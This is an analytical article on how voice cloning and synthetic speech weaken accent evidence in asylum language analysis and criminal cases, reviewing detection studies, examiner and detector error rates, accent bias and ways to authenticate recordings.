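A clone that has the regional features as often as a native speaker is close to the worst case. Clones often drift towards a standard accent. If only 20% of them had the regional features, an s of 5% would lower the ratio from 80 to about 41, and the ratio's upper limit would be 4/s instead of 1/s.

Clones could also have the features more often than genuine speakers do. A clone of someone who never left the region might always have them, while many real applicants have lived in several places. If only half of the genuine applicants had the features, the ratio would be 50 without software and about 10 if 5% of false claimants used good clones.

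The formula also assumes that analysts can't hear which voices are synthetic. If they could identify half of the synthetic voices without rejecting any genuine speaker, the ratio for the remaining recordings would be about 27 instead of 16.

Finally, s should count only software that replaces the accent, which voice conversion usually doesn't.

Nobody appears to have measured s for any kind of recording. An analyst therefore has to guess it, and could show how the conclusion changes over a range of values, as the table does.

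### Recordings made in front of an official

Thompson and colleagues note that the risk of a laboratory mistake varies widely with the circumstances of the test. The risk that a recording contains synthetic speech likewise depends on who controlled the recording and who witnessed it.

Synthetic speech is very unlikely when the analyst and the applicant sit in the same room, because the analyst can see the applicant talking and interrupt with a question. Someone with access to the office's systems could still replace or alter the recording later. If that happened for one false claimant in 10,000, the ratio would fall from 80 to 79. Applicants who imitate the accent themselves are a much bigger concern here.

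A remote interview can be nearly as safe. In Britain the applicant has to go to a booked location, but the analyst can judge only from the video call, so the officer who starts the call is the person who can confirm that the voice is the applicant's. The Home Office's October 2025 guidance leaves some doubt about whether the officer has to stay. Its summary says the officer observes the interview, but the detailed instructions say only that the officer can observe it.

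Germany's dialect software has only the sound of a telephone recording, and nobody asks the applicant questions during it, so protection against synthetic speech depends on staff being present. But synthetic speech would weaken this evidence far less than the software's ordinary errors already do. *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026) reports that the German authorities acknowledged a 15% margin of error. If the software supported 85% of true claims and 15% of false ones, a supporting result would be about 5.7 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. If 5% of false claimants also got a good synthetic voice past the staff, it would be about 4.6 times as likely.

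The risk would be greater if an office let applicants join from home on their own devices, because software could then change or replace a voice before it reached the call. The synthetic voice would still have to answer unexpected questions promptly and in the right dialect. DialectS2S can answer questions in a few Chinese dialects, but there appears to be no published equivalent for Kurmanji or Somali. Even without software, an applicant at home could have a friend from the right town speak instead.

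### Recordings the applicant supplies

Applicants may have good reasons to supply their own recordings. An old voice message could show how someone talked before moving abroad, and a counter-expert may want more speech than the official interview contains. But no official saw these recordings being made, and the applicant can choose which ones to hand over. This makes s higher than in a supervised interview, though nobody knows by how much. A counter-expert can avoid the problem by using the official recording, which applicants in Britain can request.

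An expert could compare the voice in a supplied recording with the applicant's own voice, but this may not expose a clone. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026), a practising Czech voice examiner compared real and cloned recordings of four public figures with genuine reference recordings. The researchers had made the clones with ElevenLabs in 2024, from about three minutes of speech per voice. The examiner's software gave the real recordings likelihood ratios from 3.1 to 388 in favour of the same speaker. Two of the four clones received ratios within that range, 32.7 and 14.9, and the examiner's conclusions on those two did not mention possible synthesis, although the examiner knew that some of the recordings were fake.

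The test used only one examiner and four voices, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It can happen in other cases too, because the ratio compares "same speaker" with "different speaker", and a good clone resembles the speaker whether or not that person ever said the words. Malinka and colleagues advise examiners to report separately on whose voice it is and whether the speech is human. The speaker's origin is a separate question again, because even a genuine recording of the applicant shows only how he talks.

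### Anonymous criminal recordings

A caller who leaves a threatening voicemail controls the sound until it reaches the telephone network and has an obvious reason to disguise his voice, so s is probably higher here than in any official interview. It should be much lower when the speaker doesn't know he is being recorded, as in a bugged car, or when a device records him in person. Counsel's *Identification by voice* mentions doorbell cameras as one of the newer sources of speech for criminal trials.

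The calculation also changes because the caller has usually made no claim about his origin. People from the region may use synthetic voices too, perhaps to hide the accent police would look for, and people from elsewhere have no special reason to choose this accent. Suppose that a fifth of all callers use a synthetic voice, and that one in 20 of these voices has the accent. The features then appear in 65% of calls by people from the region (0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.05) and in 1.8% of calls by others (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05), a ratio of about 36. If everyone using a synthetic voice chose this accent, and the clones showed its features as often as native speakers do, the ratio would be about 5.

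A profile with a ratio of 36 could still help police decide where to look first, but it would be a bad reason to rule anyone out. The formula from the Ripper inquiry applies again, with p now the probability that the caller spoke in his own accent. If p is 80%, having a different accent multiplies a suspect's odds by 1 − p, or one fifth.

### Documented cases

There appears to be no published case in which an asylum applicant used a synthetic voice in a language analysis, or in which police discovered that an accent they had profiled came from software. The known cases concern the speaker's identity rather than their origin. For example, Malinka and colleagues cite a 2019 report of a fraud in which a cloned voice helped cheat a chief executive out of $243,000.

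A Puerto Rican court case in early 2025 depended on whether a 76-second recording was authentic, not on where the speaker came from. In *When Voices Lie*, Fernández and Flores Báez describe the authentic voice's pitch as steady and the disputed voice's as higher and more erratic, which they consider typical of synthetic or manipulated audio. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that people's voices also change with their emotional state, health and age, and with the recording conditions, so pitch alone is a doubtful guide.

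The lack of known cases is consistent with speakers rarely using voice software in supervised interviews. It is much weaker evidence about recordings that applicants or callers make themselves, because a successful fake would normally go undetected.

### Genuine speakers who are not believed

Too much suspicion can also do harm. Suppose s is really 1%, but an official who has read a lot about deepfakes assumes it is 20%. If the claim starts at odds of 1 to 4, a favourable language report should raise its probability to about 92%, but this official would raise it only to 54%.

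General suspicion of synthetic voices would take away most of the benefit of a favourable report but leave an unfavourable one almost as damaging as before. If the features are absent, the ratio is about 0.20 with no synthetic speech and only 0.24 when s is 20%, because someone using software to sound Syrian would usually produce those features.

An official might also accuse a particular applicant of using software. In a separate listening test, Malinka and colleagues had two examiners judge single Czech sentences without their usual tools or a reference recording. One examiner accepted all 16 genuine sentences, but also 12 of 16 ElevenLabs sentences. The other judged all 16 ElevenLabs sentences synthetic, but also 11 of the 16 genuine ones. The second examiner was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to call a sentence synthetic when it was synthetic as when it was genuine (1.00 / 0.69).

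Neither examiner was confident about these mistakes, and in casework they could have declined to answer. The examiner who did the fuller comparison did not suspect any of the four genuine recordings. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an examiner who suspected half of all genuine recordings would still suspect none of four about one time in 16.

If fakes were rare, even a fairly good test would lead to false accusations against many honest people. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 supplied recordings are synthetic, and that a deepfake detector (software that scores how likely a recording is to contain synthetic speech) flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine recordings. It would flag 9 fakes and about 50 genuine recordings, so about 85% of the flagged recordings would be genuine.

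Ordinary audio processing could make detectors more likely to mistake real recordings for synthetic ones. At IAFPA's 2026 conference, Amaia Sagasti, Finnian Kelly and Anil Alexander of Oxford Wave Research, a company that makes forensic voice software, presented a test with 24 real recordings of three people. They ran the recordings through a commercial AI tool that removes echo, and made synthetic versions with the same voices and words. In the numerical representations that many detectors rely on, the cleaned-up recordings lay between the real and the synthetic ones. The researchers say they have seen commercial and open-source detectors perform poorly on such recordings in practice, though they didn't report how often a detector wrongly classifies one as fake. A lawyer who cleans up a noisy voice message to help the analyst might therefore make a client's genuine recording look fake.

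Accusing an asylum applicant of using a synthetic voice is more serious than finding that their dialect doesn't fit their claimed origin, because it alleges deliberate deception. British officials would presumably treat a synthetic voice as an attempt to conceal information, like an unexplained refusal to take part in the language analysis. They might then disbelieve everything else the applicant says, including the reasons for fleeing.

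### Real recordings dismissed as fake

A defendant can also claim that a genuine recording is synthetic. According to the University of York's *Deepfakes as forensic evidence*, this defence is increasingly plausible in cases that involve voice evidence, and analysts have no established method for examining it. Bartle, Boyle and colleagues (2026) report in *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection* that Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council and Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser regard deepfakes as a primary concern for the integrity of evidence.

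Deepfake detection may be less reliable for some accents. Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes say in *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison* that forensic laboratories lack robust ways to detect deepfakes, especially across diverse accents. If so, a defendant with a less studied accent would find it harder to prove that a recording is fake, and a victim would find it harder to prove that one is real.

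Accent evidence can sometimes help to show whether a recording is genuine or cloned. Suppose a Yorkshireman accused of leaving a threatening message says that someone cloned his voice. A matching accent proves little, because a good clone would have it too. But in the York study, text-to-speech clones of Yorkshire speakers pronounced "foot" and "strut" with different vowels, while the real speakers used the same one. If the speaker in the message uses the same vowel in both words, this counts somewhat against the defendant's claim. If 90% of genuine recordings of such speakers had this feature and 30% of clones did, the likelihood ratio in favour of a genuine recording would be 3. The actual figures would have to come from tests of the software available when the message was left. A clone made by voice conversion from another Yorkshireman's speech would have the local vowel anyway.

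A recording may also be only partly fake. Malinka and colleagues replaced one sentence in four with an ElevenLabs clone, and the examiner suspected synthesis in only one of the four recordings made this way. A dialectologist could correctly identify the speaker's origin from the three genuine sentences, even though the speaker never said the fourth, which might be a threat.

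## Tests of listeners, phoneticians and software at detecting synthetic speech

Synthetic voices undermine accent evidence less if someone can detect them. Researchers have tested how well ordinary listeners, forensic examiners and software do this. The results depend heavily on which program generated the speech, so people or software that do well against one program may do poorly against another.

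### Misses, false alarms and the equal error rate

A deepfake detector gives each recording a score, and someone chooses the threshold at which a recording counts as synthetic. At any threshold, the detector can miss a synthetic recording or raise a false alarm by flagging a genuine one. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the false alarm rate are the same. Guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

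This figure is convenient for comparing detectors, but it makes them look slightly better than they are. Researchers usually choose the threshold after the test, when they know which recordings are synthetic, whereas a laboratory has to choose it in advance. If the laboratory's recordings score differently from the test recordings, the same threshold may produce far more misses or far more false alarms. An asylum office would probably also want a different threshold, one that gives fewer false alarms even if it misses more synthetic speech.

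### Ordinary listeners

In 2025 two phoneticians at the University of Marburg presented a test modelled on a telephone scam in which the caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble. They cloned the voices of two people from 60 seconds of speech each, using ElevenLabs and Speechify, which cost 20 and 25 euros a month. 58 native speakers of German listened to 36 clips, some in studio quality and others with telephone sound, background noise or both. A third of the clips were natural, a third came from ElevenLabs and a third from Speechify.

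The listeners recognised 73% of the Speechify clones as synthetic, but only 51% of the ElevenLabs clones. They also called 31% of the natural clips synthetic. They were therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to call an ElevenLabs clone synthetic as a real voice (0.51 / 0.31), which makes their verdict very weak evidence.

People who knew the speakers did better on all three kinds of clip. Siblings were right 74% of the time and parents 71%, but grandparents, whom the scam targets, were right only 56% of the time. Each group had four to seven members, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. In an asylum case, the listener has usually never heard the applicant before and so lacks the advantage of knowing the speaker.

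Malinka and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 56 deepfake detection studies with 86,155 participants in total. In that analysis, people without special expertise were right 55.5% of the time on average. Malinka and colleagues also cite experiments in which training did not reliably improve detection. At IAFPA's 2026 conference, Justin Lo of Lancaster University cited several studies in which listeners often couldn't reliably tell synthetic from human speech, including one by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025).

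Lo's experiment tracked the eyes of twenty participants who had learned to associate four women's voices with cartoon aliens. They heard short sentences, some spoken by the women themselves and some that ElevenLabs had converted from a fifth woman's speech into one of the four voices. Participants had to look at the right alien, or at a question mark if the speaker was none of the four. They recognised the speaker in 40% of the real sentences and chose the question mark for only 30% of the converted ones. When they were right, their gaze began to differ between real and converted speech after about 0.8 seconds, so some cues are apparently available very early, though most listeners miss them.

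*I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, an online study from 2026, had a more encouraging result. American listeners judged whether recordings were authentic, partly synthetic or fully synthetic. By majority vote, they classified four of five authentic recordings and eight of ten partly synthetic ones correctly. They mistook all five fully synthetic recordings for partly synthetic ones, so they noticed that something was wrong each time but underestimated how much. However, there were only five such recordings, and asking people which parts of a recording are fake presumably makes them listen more suspiciously than they would on the telephone.

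### Forensic voice examiners

When Malinka and colleagues did their study, only three people in the Czech Republic routinely compared voices for criminal cases, and two of them took part. Both examiners judged English recordings as well as the Czech ones described earlier. The fakes came from ElevenLabs and from YourTTS, a free system released in 2022.

In recordings that were entirely synthetic, the examiners detected 94% of the YourTTS sentences in English and 84% in Czech, but 65% and 63% of the ElevenLabs sentences. Detection fell by a similar amount in both languages, so the difficulty of judging a foreign language can't fully explain the drop. Two examiners also differed sharply, one trusting and the other suspicious, which the averages don't show.

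Malinka and colleagues compared the two examiners with 82 untrained listeners who had heard the same English recordings, using a score that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. On full ElevenLabs clones, the examiners scored 0.79 and the untrained listeners 0.48. When only one sentence in four was an ElevenLabs clone, both groups did badly (0.35 and 0.29). When that one sentence came from YourTTS, the untrained listeners did better than the examiners, scoring 0.90 against 0.68. Two examiners are too few to support firm conclusions about the profession, but professional experience evidently didn't help with every kind of fake.

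The examiner who did the fuller comparison suspected all four full clones made with YourTTS, the older system. The speaker comparison software gave each a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that the evidence favoured a different speaker. The examiner did not suspect two of the ElevenLabs clones, even though one had an average pitch of about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the genuine reference recording.

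### Measuring vowels

A phonetician can measure individual sounds and compare them with genuine recordings of the same person, rather than rely on an overall impression. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, did this for six American speakers, four from YouTube interviews and two from studio collections. They cloned each voice with two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Parrot AI, and generated more than 250 sentences per speaker.

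They measured each vowel's formants, the resonances of the mouth and throat, which shift as a speaker moves the tongue and lips. For each speaker they built one statistical model of the real vowels and another of the cloned ones. The likelihood ratio for a new vowel x is then

LR = P(x | real model) / P(x | clone model)

The vowel of "foot" worked best for all six speakers, with equal error rates between 4.4% and 15.1%. Average pitch worked poorly, at 31% to 42%, and the usual summary measures of a whole voice were not much better. This fits other evidence that clones copy a voice's general character better than the details of its pronunciation.

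As a baseline, Yang and colleagues also tried to distinguish genuine recordings of the same person made at different times, usually more than three years apart. For the "foot" vowel, the equal error rate was between 17% and 28%. Clones were therefore easier to distinguish from genuine recordings than genuine recordings from different times were from each other. But 17% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so a person's vowels can differ noticeably between two genuine recordings. A mismatch in an asylum applicant's vowels would be much weaker evidence of cloning if the only reference recording were five years old and she had since lived among speakers of another dialect.

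The method also works best in conditions an examiner rarely has. The researchers knew which programs had made the clones and could generate plenty of examples, whereas an examiner may have only one suspicious voicemail from an unknown program. The two studio speakers had the highest error rates, so some of the difference between the YouTube speakers and their clones may come from background noise rather than pronunciation.

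The Metropolitan Police and the University of York are developing a method for detecting synthetic speech. Anna Bartle and colleagues, who presented the project at the IAFPA conference, plan to combine phonetic features, including breathing and hesitations, with signal measurements and automatic detectors. They have not yet tested the combination on unseen recordings.

### Speaker recognition software and clones

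Forensic laboratories often use speaker recognition software, which scores how similar two voices are. Such software can easily accept a cloned voice as the real speaker's, because a clone is made to resemble that speaker's voice.

Linda Gerlach, Amaia Sagasti and Anil Alexander of Oxford Wave Research tested voice clones made with Qwen3-TTS, a free system that runs offline without the safeguards of commercial services. They cloned seven speakers of British English, each from a single recording, and had the clones repeat what the speakers had said in their other recordings. In the example they presented at the IAFPA conference, the company's recognition software gave the clones much the same scores as real recordings of the same man, and his average formants overlapped with the clones'. The researchers recommend adding deepfake detection to every analysis. Their company sells a detector,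 but the results support the advice.

At the same conference, Julia Roegner, Simon Werner and Angelika Braun presented a test at Trier University in which the results depended heavily on the procedure. They cloned one German speaker 30 times with ElevenLabs and 30 times with Zonos, an open system, and compared the clones with genuine recordings using different recognition software. In one-to-one comparisons of recordings, the software rejected all the comparisons with ElevenLabs clones and 90% of those with Zonos clones. When they combined four genuine recordings into one reference, it accepted half of the ElevenLabs clones and all 30 Zonos clones.

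An examiner would normally expect a comparison to be more reliable with more reference material, so this result is worrying, though it comes from one voice and one program.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

Detectors that do well on familiar fakes often fail on new ones. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025) describes a program trained on 5,399 genuine and 5,399 cloned recordings, using a common numerical summary of the sound. On other recordings from the same collection, 98% of those it flagged were clones. On 24 recordings from elsewhere, half of them clones, the figure was 50%, no better than flagging recordings at random.

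The researchers also tested Hive, a commercial detector that reports the probability that a recording is cloned, on clones of a 66-year-old Argentinian man's voice. When the clone said something different from the sample used to make it, as a forger's clone normally would, the probability averaged 0.86. Hive did worse when the researchers added loud babble from other voices or amplified the recording until it distorted, both of which are common in real evidence. It passed all four genuine sentences in each condition, but four sentences from one man can't show how often it would flag genuine speech as cloned.

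*XMAD-Bench* (2025) tested detectors on a larger scale, with 669 hours of speech in seven languages, including Arabic. The detectors generally performed poorly on its hardest test, which used genuine speech from new sources and fakes from programs whose output was not in their training data.

Detection software can model how a particular person talks instead of how fakes sound. *Profiling the Voice* (2026) describes a method that learns how a speaker normally pronounces each speech sound, using only genuine recordings. It then scores how well each sound in a suspicious recording fits that pattern, so an examiner can see which sounds look wrong. The researchers tested it on well-known people, using about 1% of each person's genuine recordings for reference.

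The equal error rate was 11.4% in Chinese and 7.2% in English, while nine existing detectors had error rates between 40% and 69%, close to guessing or worse. This comparison exaggerates the method's advantage, because the underlying speech model, which other researchers had already trained to detect deepfakes, had error rates of 21.1% and 14.0% without the personal profiles. The profiles therefore roughly halved the errors. An asylum office could build such a profile from its own interview with the applicant, but police with an anonymous voicemail have no genuine recordings to build one from.

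Combining people and software may help a little too. Manuel Otero-Gonzalez and colleagues played 80 Spanish and Japanese clips, half of them ElevenLabs clones, to 54 listeners and ran them through a neural network trained on other fakes. They reported at the IAFPA conference that the combined judgments were better than those of the listeners or the network alone. Given one real and one cloned clip, the combined system would pick the clone about 84% of the time. This would help in deciding which recordings to examine more closely, but it is far from accurate enough to justify accusing anyone.

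### Mixed accents as a sign of synthesis

Voice clones often get accents wrong, so accent might help detect them. Leite, Valadares and Biscainho (2026) tested this in *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features*. Brazilians pronounce some sounds differently by region, including r and s at the end of a syllable, and d and t before certain vowels. The researchers suspected that text-to-speech systems, which learn from recordings from all over the country, would mix these pronunciations.

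To measure the mixing, they calculated the entropy of each speaker's choices:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the time that a speaker uses each pronunciation. A speaker who always pronounces s the same way scores 0, and one who uses two pronunciations equally often scores 1. Synthetic voices switched between pronunciations more than human speakers did for r, d and t, but not for s.

Leite and colleagues then compared 364 human speakers with 57 ready-made synthetic voices from eight providers, including systems that were not in the software's training data. Using only accent-related features and many sentences per voice, they reached equal error rates as low as 2.5%. But on two collections of clones of particular people, a similar set of features had equal error rates of 15% and 37%. They suggest that a clone can follow the accent of the person it copies, which makes its pronunciation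 more consistent. A forger who wants a particular regional accent would probably use a clone, so these features are weakest against the fakes that an asylum office would most need to detect.

It could also point to the wrong people. Such software might well have flagged the teenager from near Damascus, who mixed Egyptian and Syrian pronunciations. Leite and colleagues did not report separate results for people who had moved between regions, which an asylum office would need before using this clue.

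### Why noise removal blurs the question

Some software for cleaning up recordings now works much like voice synthesis. Older programs mostly turned down the parts of a recording that contained noise, while newer ones may use a neural network to generate a new version of the speech without the noise or echo. Sagasti, Kelly and Alexander, whose echo-removal test was described earlier, give Adobe's speech enhancer and ElevenLabs' voice isolator as examples. Some new compression methods also use a neural network to rebuild the sound during playback.

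A cleaned-up recording is hard to classify as real or fake, because a computer generated the sound but the right person said the words. Sagasti and colleagues call a recording fake only if someone has invented or stolen the speaker's identity or changed what the speaker said, so by their definition an enhanced recording is real. A detector that looks for traces of synthesis may still flag it, and would be right in the narrow sense that the sound is synthetic. Sagasti and colleagues propose that detectors report which kind of processing a recording has been through instead of choosing between "real" and "fake".

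Enhancing a recording could also change the accent, even if it leaves the speaker and the words unchanged. A program that rebuilds a faint consonant has to estimate what it was and, like text-to-speech, might favour the standard pronunciation. Nobody appears to have tested this with regional accents, so a dialectologist should work from the original file where possible.

### Languages and accents

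Asylum offices would use detectors on languages that developers have mostly neglected. In *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026), Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues ran 11 public detectors on 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages. They set each detector's threshold at its equal error rate on standard test collections and kept it there for every language. The table shows how much of the synthetic speech four of the detectors caught.

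| Language | AASIST3 | W2V2-300 | SLS | Nes2Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 62% | 11% | 6% |
| Farsi | 100% | 64% | 20% | 0% |
| Armenian | 100% | 76% | 38% | 46% |
| Swahili | 100% | 28% | 5% | 3% |
| Chechen | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Detection results differ between languages partly because Borodin and colleagues used different text-to-speech programs for them, but large differences remained when the program was the same. AASIST3, for example, detected nearly all of one program's Danish speech but almost none of its Welsh speech.

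AASIST3 may have done so well in the table only because it labels most recordings synthetic. At the threshold used, it wrongly flagged about 41% of the genuine speech in the standard collections. The new collection contains no genuine speech, so it cannot be used to measure how often the detector would wrongly flag real speakers of Farsi or Chechen. Borodin and colleagues left genuine speech out because existing recordings would differ from the synthetic ones in other ways, and a detector might react to those differences.

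They also say that several detectors do noticeably worse in languages with few recordings, but in their own averages, ten of the 11 detectors caught slightly more synthetic speech in those languages than across all 66. Performance varies unpredictably from one language to the next, which may be just as bad for an asylum office.

A competition that did include genuine speech found smaller differences. *AT-ADD* (2026) grouped 58 languages by how many training recordings the entrants had. On a combined score for real and fake recordings, the five best systems averaged 81.7% for the languages with the least data and 86.8% for those with the most. The best system scored 90.2% and 91.8%. More training data therefore helps somewhat, but a good system can do nearly as well with little.

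Researchers have only recently begun to study specifically whether detectors treat different groups of speakers equally, according to *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), which concentrates on gender. *SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors' performance varied with the speaker's sex, age and language. *DeepFense* (2026) warns that an overall equal error rate can hide such differences.

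Regional accents have received even less attention. In *ArFake*, Elsetohy, Ehab and colleagues (2025) created synthetic speech in eight Arabic dialects and tested detectors on a dialect they had not been trained on. No false alarm rate appears to have been published for the regional varieties of Kurmanji, Somali or Pashto.

Onda, Fukayama and colleagues report in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) that some software for rating how natural speech sounds gives real people lower scores the stronger their foreign accent. This software doesn't detect deepfakes, but a detector that had learned to associate unusual pronunciation with synthesis would similarly be more likely to mistake real people with strong foreign accents for synthetic voices.

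Human listeners may be biased too. Jun Liu, Leah Bradshaw and Eleanor Chodroff told 40 British and American listeners that 16 voices were all synthetic and asked for their impressions. The listeners rated Yorkshire voices the most trustworthy and standard southern British voices the most professional. In their IAFPA conference abstract, the researchers warn that such stereotypes may influence whether people think a voice is real. Their experiment couldn't test this directly because the listeners had been told that every voice was synthetic.

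### What a positive result means

In the earlier example, 1% of the supplied recordings were synthetic. The detector flagged 90% of the synthetic recordings and 5% of the genuine ones, so about 85% of the recordings it flagged were genuine.

A flag still raises the probability that a recording is fake from 1% to 15%, because fakes are 18 times as likely as genuine recordings to be flagged (0.90 / 0.05). For a flagged recording to be more likely fake than genuine, the developers would have to bring the false alarm rate below about 0.9% without missing more fakes.

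The share of fakes matters as much as the detector's quality. The table applies the same error rates to 10,000 recordings in three situations.

| Recordings that are synthetic | Fakes flagged | Genuine speakers flagged | Chance that a flagged recording is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 in 5 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

The top row might describe interviews that officials record themselves, where nearly all the accusations from running a detector on everyone would be false. The bottom row might describe a batch of threatening voicemails that police already have reason to suspect. The detector is more useful for clearing recordings than for flagging fakes. Of the 9,415 recordings it passes in the middle row, only 10 are fake.

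An overall false alarm rate of 5% can also hide a much higher rate for speakers of some dialects. Suppose that a tenth of the speakers in the middle row use a particular dialect, and that the detector flags 23% of its genuine speakers but only 3% of other genuine speakers. It would flag about 228 of the 990 genuine speakers of the dialect and 267 of the other 8,910, for the same total of 495. If fakes were equally common in both groups, the detector would also flag 9 of the 10 fakes in the dialect. Only about 4% of the flagged recordings in that dialect would then be synthetic, compared with 23% of the other flagged recordings.

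## Ways to authenticate a recording and a speaker

Anyone who relies on the accent in a recording should ask whether the recording is unaltered, whether the person in question produced the speech live, and whether the speech shows the claimed origin. Good procedures can often settle the first two questions, but not where the speaker comes from. Suppose a Jordanian tells the British authorities that he is Syrian, then talks to an analyst for half an hour in his own voice. The recording is complete and every word is his, but the analyst still has to tell Syrian speech from Jordanian. An altered recording doesn't disprove a claim either, since a Syrian refugee might cut a private remark out of an old voice message before handing it over.

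Authentication can only restore the weight that accent evidence had before synthetic voices existed. In the earlier example, where 5% of false claimants used good clones, excluding every clone would raise the likelihood ratio from about 16 back to 80. Excluding clones would help very little where people on both sides of a border share the same accent features, because accent is weak evidence there even without clones.

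### Supervised recording

The most direct protection is for the authority to make the recording itself. An official checks the applicant's identity, for example against a photograph or fingerprints taken at registration, and then watches the applicant speak into the office's microphone. The office logs everyone who handles the file afterwards.

The office can also protect the file with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's entire contents. If someone replaces even a single syllable, the code changes. *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication*, last revised in 2018 by SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, advises examiners to hash the first copy they can obtain and protect it from changes. A hash shows only that the file is the same as when someone calculated the code, so the office should calculate it as soon as the interview ends and store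 it where the people who handle the file can't alter it.

Nobody appears to have measured how often supervised recording fails. It would fail if a friend from the right town attended in the applicant's place and the official didn't notice, or if an insider swapped the file before anyone hashed it. It also doesn't prevent an applicant from imitating an accent himself.

The authority pays for the rooms and staff, and applicants may have to travel. Applicants also give up some privacy. At IAFPA's 2026 conference, Cambier-Langeveld pointed out that European law usually treats speech recordings as personal data, and that speech can reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions or health. Removing the name from a recording may not make it anonymous, because voice recognition might still identify the speaker. An office that kept recordings to test its analysts would have to address these privacy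 concerns.

### Picture naming

An applicant can rehearse a life story more easily than answers to questions he can't predict. Peter Gottschligg, an independent expert in Vienna who has analysed language for European authorities and courts since 1999, often has interviewees name pictures, a method he described at IAFPA's 2025 conference. The analyst chooses objects whose names or pronunciations, according to published descriptions, differ between dialects. Pictures of a school and a park, for example, would test whether someone follows the Aleppo pattern of *madrase* and *hadiqa*.

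Showing an interviewee pictures can immediately bring out useful words that might not come up in half an hour of free conversation. Pictures can also supply several examples of a pattern that would otherwise occur only once. The interviewer doesn't have to say the words first, so the interviewee has less opportunity to copy the interviewer's dialect. Pictures often prompt comments and stories too, so the sample includes more than a list of nouns.

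If an interviewee gives an unexpected word, Gottschligg may remind him to use his home dialect or tell him that the answer wasn't the expected one, and let him correct it. He argues that this helps genuine speakers who have lived abroad for years, and strengthens the evidence against people who still can't produce the expected word. It could also help an impostor who knows both words by showing him which one to avoid. The analyst should therefore report the first answer, the hint and the second answer, so that a judge can see how much help the interviewee had.

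He also looks at what people think a picture shows. If someone mistakes a tool they should know for one used only elsewhere, this may suggest that they grew up somewhere else, but a city teenager could make the same mistake about a farm tool. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in MN and KY, a British analyst drawing such a conclusion would also have to show expertise in local life.

Gottschligg describes his practice but reports no error rates. Measuring them would require testing the practice on people of known origin, as it would for language analysis in general.

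Picture naming is a better defence against text-to-speech than against voice conversion. Someone using text-to-speech has to type the right local word and play it without an obvious delay, while someone using voice conversion can just say it. An accomplice who could see the picture might whisper the answer through an earpiece, so the task works best in a supervised room. The analyst does most of the work, because each pair of neighbouring dialects needs its own set of pictures.

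### Challenges on live calls

A listener can ask a remote speaker to do something that voice software does badly. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed this for telephone calls, based on the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The caller has to perform a task, and software checks whether he did it, whether the voice stayed the same and whether the sound became distorted.

Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, tested 20 such tasks. They recorded 100 people, half on computers and half on smartphones, mostly reading sentences aloud while doing each task. They then used FreeVC, a free voice conversion system, to turn each person's recordings into the voices of the other 99, which produced 1.6 million fakes. They scored every recording for distortion:

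distortion = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

C is 1 if software judged that the speaker did the task and 0 if not. W is the share of the words' information that speech recognition software lost, and R is an automatic naturalness rating out of 5. A high score means the task spoiled the recording.

The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen fake scored worse than a randomly chosen genuine recording, so 50% is no better than guessing.

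| Task | Average distortion, fakes | Average distortion, genuine speech | Chance that the fake scores worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 11% | 5% | 56% |
| Speaking over instrumental music | 53% | 17% | 98% |
| Cupping a hand over the mouth | 46% | 9% | 97% |
| Saying foreign words | 47% | 6% | 97% |
| Whispering | 53% | 22% | 92% |
| Imitating another accent | 21% | 18% | 57% |
| Clapping while speaking | 22% | 19% | 51% |

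The ten best tasks averaged 88.7%. Asking callers to imitate an accent barely helped, presumably because voice conversion keeps the source speaker's accent, even a faked one.

Mittal and colleagues then had people judge a harder set of recordings, half of them fake. These listeners were right 72.6% of the time on their own and 79.4% of the time with a suggestion from the software. Accuracy rose to 84.5% when the software also decided the cases that listeners were unsure about, but this was still below the software's 87.7% alone. The software's suggestions corrected many of the listeners' mistakes, but when the software was wrong, it misled them in 29.8% of cases.

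These results probably overstate how well the tasks would work today. Six of the nine tasks an earlier team had tried no longer worked well against FreeVC, which is now old. Mittal and colleagues also left out text-to-speech because the systems they considered were poor at emotion and rhythm, but that may no longer be true of current systems. An office that used such tasks would have to keep testing them against new software.

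The tasks could also disadvantage honest callers. Human checkers thought that only 43% of participants had properly followed the instruction to hold their nose while speaking. A bank can respond to a failed test by calling the customer back, but an asylum office might treat it as evidence of deceit. Applicants may find it humiliating to sing or whisper through a cupped hand to an official, and some people with speech or hearing difficulties couldn't do it. Whispering also removes the melody of speech, so the analyst would need a separate sample of ordinary talk. Police can't use these tasks to check a voicemail, because the caller has to respond live.

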